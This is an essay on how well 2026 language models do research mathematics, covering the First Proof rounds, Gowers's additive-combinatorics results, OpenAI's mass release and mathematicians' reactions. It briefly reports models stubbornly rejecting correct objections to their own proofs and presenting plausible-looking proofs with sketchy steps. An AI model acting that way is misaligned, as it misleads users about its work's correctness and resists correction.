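The third round, in October 2026, gave systems a reason to admit failure. A solution could score anywhere from −1 to 1 for correctness, while a blank or an acknowledged partial result scored 0. If a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, then submitting a proof that has probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, which is better than leaving a blank only if p is more than one half.

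First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil, by then running mainly on GPT-6 Astra, got nine of the ten problems right, and that Astra alone got seven. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's harness, Siege, declined to submit solutions to five problems and got three of the other five right. Its low score partly reflects caution, and doesn't show whether the five proofs it held back were wrong. The system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, solved none of the problems, and every solution it submitted contained major errors.

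The problems and the scoring both changed between rounds, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Still, "garbage answers" no longer fairly describes what the best systems usually produce, though it fits the weakest system in the October test. The strongest models still make mistakes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI had withdrawn 3 and repaired 14 of its 372 October results within days.

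### What happens when someone objects?

Each system in the second and third rounds had one attempt and no further conversation, so the referees could not tell it about its errors, as Hamkins did. Other researchers have tested whether models can find errors when acting as referees. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turns the second round's referee reports into such a test. It keeps only solutions on which the referees agreed and merges their comments into a list of known errors for the model to find.

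*Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a case in which one model wrote a proof and others reviewed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a purported proof that the answer to a problem was 3/5 and that a known bound of 2/3 was too loose. Both claims were wrong. A Gemini reviewer found fatal flaws in the argument, and a GPT reviewer rejected it too. The software also logged a "no" from Claude, but only because of a connection error.

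This is a single example, but it suggests that a user who meets the stubbornness Hamkins described should take the proof to a fresh conversation instead of arguing. A model asked to review the proof may find an error that it would deny as the author, especially if its training rewarded human approval.

Neither BrokenMath nor First Proof measured how often a model rejects a correct objection to its own proof, so the evidence for the second fault Hamkins describes comes mainly from individual accounts like his. First Proof has already published much of the material needed to test it. A researcher could send the referees' objections to the systems that wrote the 22 failed solutions and count how often they reject them. The researcher could also send made-up objections to the systems that wrote the five solutions the editors rated essentially flawless, and count how often they accept them. Five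 solutions are too few for a precise figure, but the same method would work on any larger set of refereed proofs.

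## Can a language model be a mathematical collaborator?

Hamkins knows what good collaboration is like, because he does most of his mathematics with other people. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he has nearly a hundred co-authors and could never have worked alone for years, as Andrew Wiles did on Fermat's Last Theorem. Many of his papers began on MathOverflow. Someone posts a question, he answers part of it, another person sees how to finish, and the three write a paper.

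Hamkins described in detail a collaboration with his co-author Corey Evans, a US national master who had coached Hamkins's son. Hamkins wanted positions in infinite chess where White is certain to win but Black decides how many moves that takes, whether a thousand or a million. He knew what features such a position needed, but his chess wasn't strong enough to get the details right. Evans would point out that a pawn was hanging, or that a bishop could get out of its cage, and Hamkins would fix the position and show it to him again. After many rounds, their arguments were correct.

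Hamkins made almost all the positions himself but still called Evans "invaluable", so a collaborator doesn't have to supply the main ideas. Evans found real errors and said exactly where they were, rather than inventing errors or denying them.

Hamkins likes simple arguments for surprising results, and cares less about whether the result is new. If he can't hold every step in his head at once, he worries that the argument is wrong, though he acknowledged that Lean might reduce that worry. A long, correct proof from a model could be of little use to Hamkins even if it satisfied a mathematician who only wants the answer.

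Fridman, speaking about programming, thought that users have to do much of the work by giving the model everything they can from their past work and way of thinking. He said he gets inspiration more than answers, because the model knows more than he does and can connect distant subjects. He ended by saying that models have a great deal of programming in their training data. Hamkins said "It's probably true" right after that and then discussed training data himself, so he may have been agreeing only with Fridman's last point.

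### Whose ideas are they?

Hamkins suspected that when other mathematicians reported success with AI, those mathematicians had supplied the ideas themselves over a great deal of interaction. Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, describes a good test of this. He used a publicly available model, and said that his own mathematical input was zero and that he hadn't done anything clever with the prompts.

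The problems came from a paper by Mel Nathanson. He considered the sums you get by adding every pair of numbers in a set of k whole numbers, including each number to itself. The set {0, 1, 2} gives five different sums and {0, 1, 3} gives six. Nathanson asked how large the numbers have to be to achieve every possible count of sums, and had shown that numbers up to 2ᵏ − 1 are enough. After 17 minutes, ChatGPT proved that numbers up to a fixed multiple of k² are enough, which is the best possible rate of growth. When k is 20, 2ᵏ − 1 is more than a million and k² is 400. As Gowers reads it, Nathanson's construction essentially uses powers of 2, and the model replaced them with a more compact kind of set that mathematicians already knew.

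Gowers then asked about sums of h numbers instead of two, which is much harder. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had already worked out which counts are possible when k is large. His sets included geometric series such as 1, 4, 16, 64, sometimes with 0 added. He used them because they contain a few coincidences, where two different selections have the same sum, such as 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0. Each coincidence lowers the count by one, so he could adjust the count by changing the length of the series. But the numbers in a geometric series grow exponentially. Rajagopal asked the model, through Gowers, whether he could use much smaller numbers instead. He had no idea whether this was possible.

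The model kept the kind of coincidence found in a geometric series, but without making each number four times the last. It started with numbers u₁, …, uᵣ with no coincidences among themselves, then added 0 and the multiples 4u₁, …, 4uᵣ. Now u₁ + u₁ + u₁ + u₁ = 4u₁ + 0 + 0 + 0, and likewise for every other u. Each multiple only has to be four times its own u, so the numbers can be far smaller than in a geometric series. The new set has about half as many coincidences as a geometric series of the same size, which is enough.

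Rajagopal said the idea was, as far as he could tell, "completely original", and that he would have been very proud to find it after a week or two of thought, while the model took less than an hour. Gowers thought the result would make a perfectly reasonable chapter of a combinatorics PhD thesis, though he stressed how heavily it relied on Rajagopal's work.

People contributed a lot here. Nathanson posed the problem. Rajagopal built the framework, asked the question that led to the new idea, and checked the proof. Gowers chose the problem and told the model to keep going. But the model came up with the construction after a handful of prompts, so Hamkins's suspicion was wrong in this case. Gowers also didn't need to explain his way of thinking to the model, as Fridman recommended, because the published papers already provided the context.

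Gowers warned that combinatorics may be unusually favourable to LLMs, because people who work in it tend to start from a definite question. Mathematicians in other fields often start from a group of ideas and see where it leads, and he didn't know how well a model would tell interesting observations from dull ones. Hamkins works in the second way. He said he plays around with an idea, changing little things and trying it on his favourite examples until he sees a path to something interesting.

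The other famous case from May 2026 involved even less human help, but it is harder to check. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that, for any ε > 0, the number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) describes the disproof as AI-generated and says that it emerged while the company was evaluating an unreleased model. Johnson reports Sébastien Bubeck as saying that a general model produced it with no human input and no fine-tuning for mathematics.

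The GitHub repository *Erdos90*, by plby, contains a formal proof of the counterexample in Lean. The proof settles the mathematics, but it can't show who had the ideas. We have to rely on OpenAI for that, because outsiders couldn't try the model. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* suggests that a model from before the announcement could find the same disproof. If so, we learn less from the case about OpenAI's progress and more about the tools that ordinary mathematicians already had.

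A counterexample requires only one object, and you can keep guessing until you find it, whereas a proof has to cover every case. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* explains this in its report on a blog post that Gowers published in August. This was a fair warning about the best-known results of the summer, but it applies poorly to the next batch. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results OpenAI released in October.

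### A theorem from Hamkins's own field

One of the October results concerns the axiom of choice. According to the Partition Principle, if you can map a set A onto a set B, so that every member of B has something sent to it, then you can map B into A without sending two members of B to the same member of A.

Russell's socks show how the Partition Principle differs from the axiom of choice. Sending each sock to its own pair maps the socks onto the pairs, so by the Partition Principle you can assign a different sock to every pair. With the axiom of choice this is easy, because you can choose a sock from each pair and assign it to that pair. But the principle would also allow the sock assigned to a pair to come from another pair, so it seems to require less than the axiom does.

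The question was whether the Partition Principle implies the axiom of choice. According to Gilson's *Iterating PP-packages without Choice* (2026), Bertrand Russell conjectured in 1906 that the two are equivalent. OpenAI's model proved that they are not equivalent. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release as of 7 October, lists the theorem as "The Partition Principle does not imply Choice", alongside eight other entries in logic and computability. Gilson had claimed a proof of the same theorem in January.

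Hamkins could not have used this model either. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the results to an internal model that the company was still working to release. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt. That would allow almost none of the interaction Hamkins suspected, although OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results.

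Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI tried the model on about 4,000 open problems, so the 372 results represent a success rate of roughly one in eleven. That rate matters more than the total to a mathematician with one particular problem in mind. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

People had also invented many of the methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his own in two of the solutions. The trick replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave in the long run. Sauer wrote that the two problems "could not be farther apart" and called the solutions "deeply creative". He hadn't thought of using his trick on those problems. Fridman had talked about this sort of connection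 between distant subjects, and human mathematicians regularly get credit for making one.

Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof by 10 October. Quanta Magazine reported a lower figure, one third, but the two may have counted differently, since the release contained 722 papers on the 372 problems. The Partition Principle result did come with Lean code, but the set theorist best placed to judge the paper called the code "enormous" and did not read it.

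That set theorist was Karagila, writing in *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics* (2026). He had promised on his website to give a bottle of whisky to anyone who solved the problem. People were asking whether he would now send one to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and he refused. He had a stake in the matter, since he had written in an older post that he was trying to prove the same theorem himself by what he called "more traditional methods".

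He complained that he couldn't follow the proof, though he didn't claim it was wrong. After more than 15 years of working on the axiom of choice, he can usually understand a paper in the area by skimming it, but he couldn't with this one. The terminology was slightly off, and he wouldn't have expected some of the lemmas in such a paper. The paper cited one of his articles as a basic introduction to a technique, though he would not have chosen that article, and it relied on at least three sets of unpublished lecture notes, including his own. He thought a journal should reject it without sending it to referees.

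Karagila also objected that hundreds of badly written papers had arrived at once, and that specialists would have to drop their own research and students to make sense of them. He compared this to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by flooding it with requests. He argued that if OpenAI wanted to help, it could have asked a few experts to improve the writing first.

Nobody seems to have answered him directly. OpenAI had conceded part of the point two days earlier, when it promised better citations and exposition in future releases and said it would fund workshops on understanding the major results. It had also taken advice from an independent group of mathematicians. Among the reactions that Proofs and Prompts collected, Henry Wilton's was similar to Karagila's. Wilton found at a glance that the papers "vary wildly in quality" and expected that digesting those in his area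 would take months of work.

The best argument against Karagila is that bad writing is easier to fix than bad mathematics. When Gowers found ChatGPT's first proof rambling, he asked for a version in the style of a normal preprint and had one in under three minutes. But tidier prose may not be enough. For the harder result about sums of h numbers, Gowers would have had to read Rajagopal's paper carefully before he could follow the model's paper, so he sent it to someone who already knew the subject. Karagila already knew the subject when he read a model's argument about the Partition Principle, and he still couldn't follow it.

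Hamkins would probably see merit on both sides. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a new result with a complicated argument is "great because you proved something new", but that he would still want to see a simple argument. Searches found no later statement from him about AI, so it is unknown whether this theorem changed his mind.

### One mathematician's year with LLMs

Most mathematicians don't have access to unreleased models. Aaron Pixton's notes, written a year apart, give a better idea of what it's like to work with the public ones day to day. In August 2026, much of the value he got from LLMs came from code, literature searches and typesetting, as it had the year before, and he estimated that they sped up his research by at most about 15%.

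The figure is small because those tasks never took much of Pixton's time. If a mathematician spends a tenth of the week on coding and searching, a tool that did all of it instantly would let them do only about 11% more research. Pixton is limited by how well he understands the mathematics, which mostly depends on how long he has thought about it alone or talked about it with other mathematicians.

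The one real change, he thought, was that in 2026 some conversations with LLMs began to help his understanding more than they hurt it. The most useful were what he calls sanity checks, in which he writes out a statement he is stuck on and asks the model whether there is an easy counterexample or a standard proof he has forgotten. This is close to what Evans did for Hamkins, and it avoids much of the trouble with false proofs, because a quick look at the reply is usually enough to tell whether the model has found something. Idrissi uses LLMs much more freely and sees no reason to let them prove a lemma but not a main theorem. He too finds that their objections to an argument often save him time.

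A sanity check still takes some effort. Pixton has to explain any special definitions he is using, which supports Fridman's view that the user has to provide a lot of context. A serious answer can take up to three hours, so he often asks just before a break. Sometimes writing the question clears up the problem and he doesn't need the answer, so some of the benefit comes from the user's own work.

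Pixton was less impressed with LLMs as teachers. He found that their explanations either give far too much detail or shorten the mathematics until it is wrong or meaningless. He considers their summaries of papers especially dangerous, because they can leave out a condition that a theorem depends on.

LLMs had also not been particularly useful for solving his own research problems. He admired the unit-distance disproof, but thought that such successes hide how often models fail on really hard problems. Many of his problems are also open-ended, such as finding a good formula, and he found models weaker at these than at proving or disproving a definite statement. Gowers had wondered in May whether models had this weakness.

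In one recent case, Pixton asked a model to prove a statement by a method he suggested. It returned a proof in four steps. The first contained a small observation he had missed, but the other three relied on plausible lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to understand them and get the model to fix them, then gave up and found a better argument himself. He concluded that he should have taken the observation and ignored the rest.
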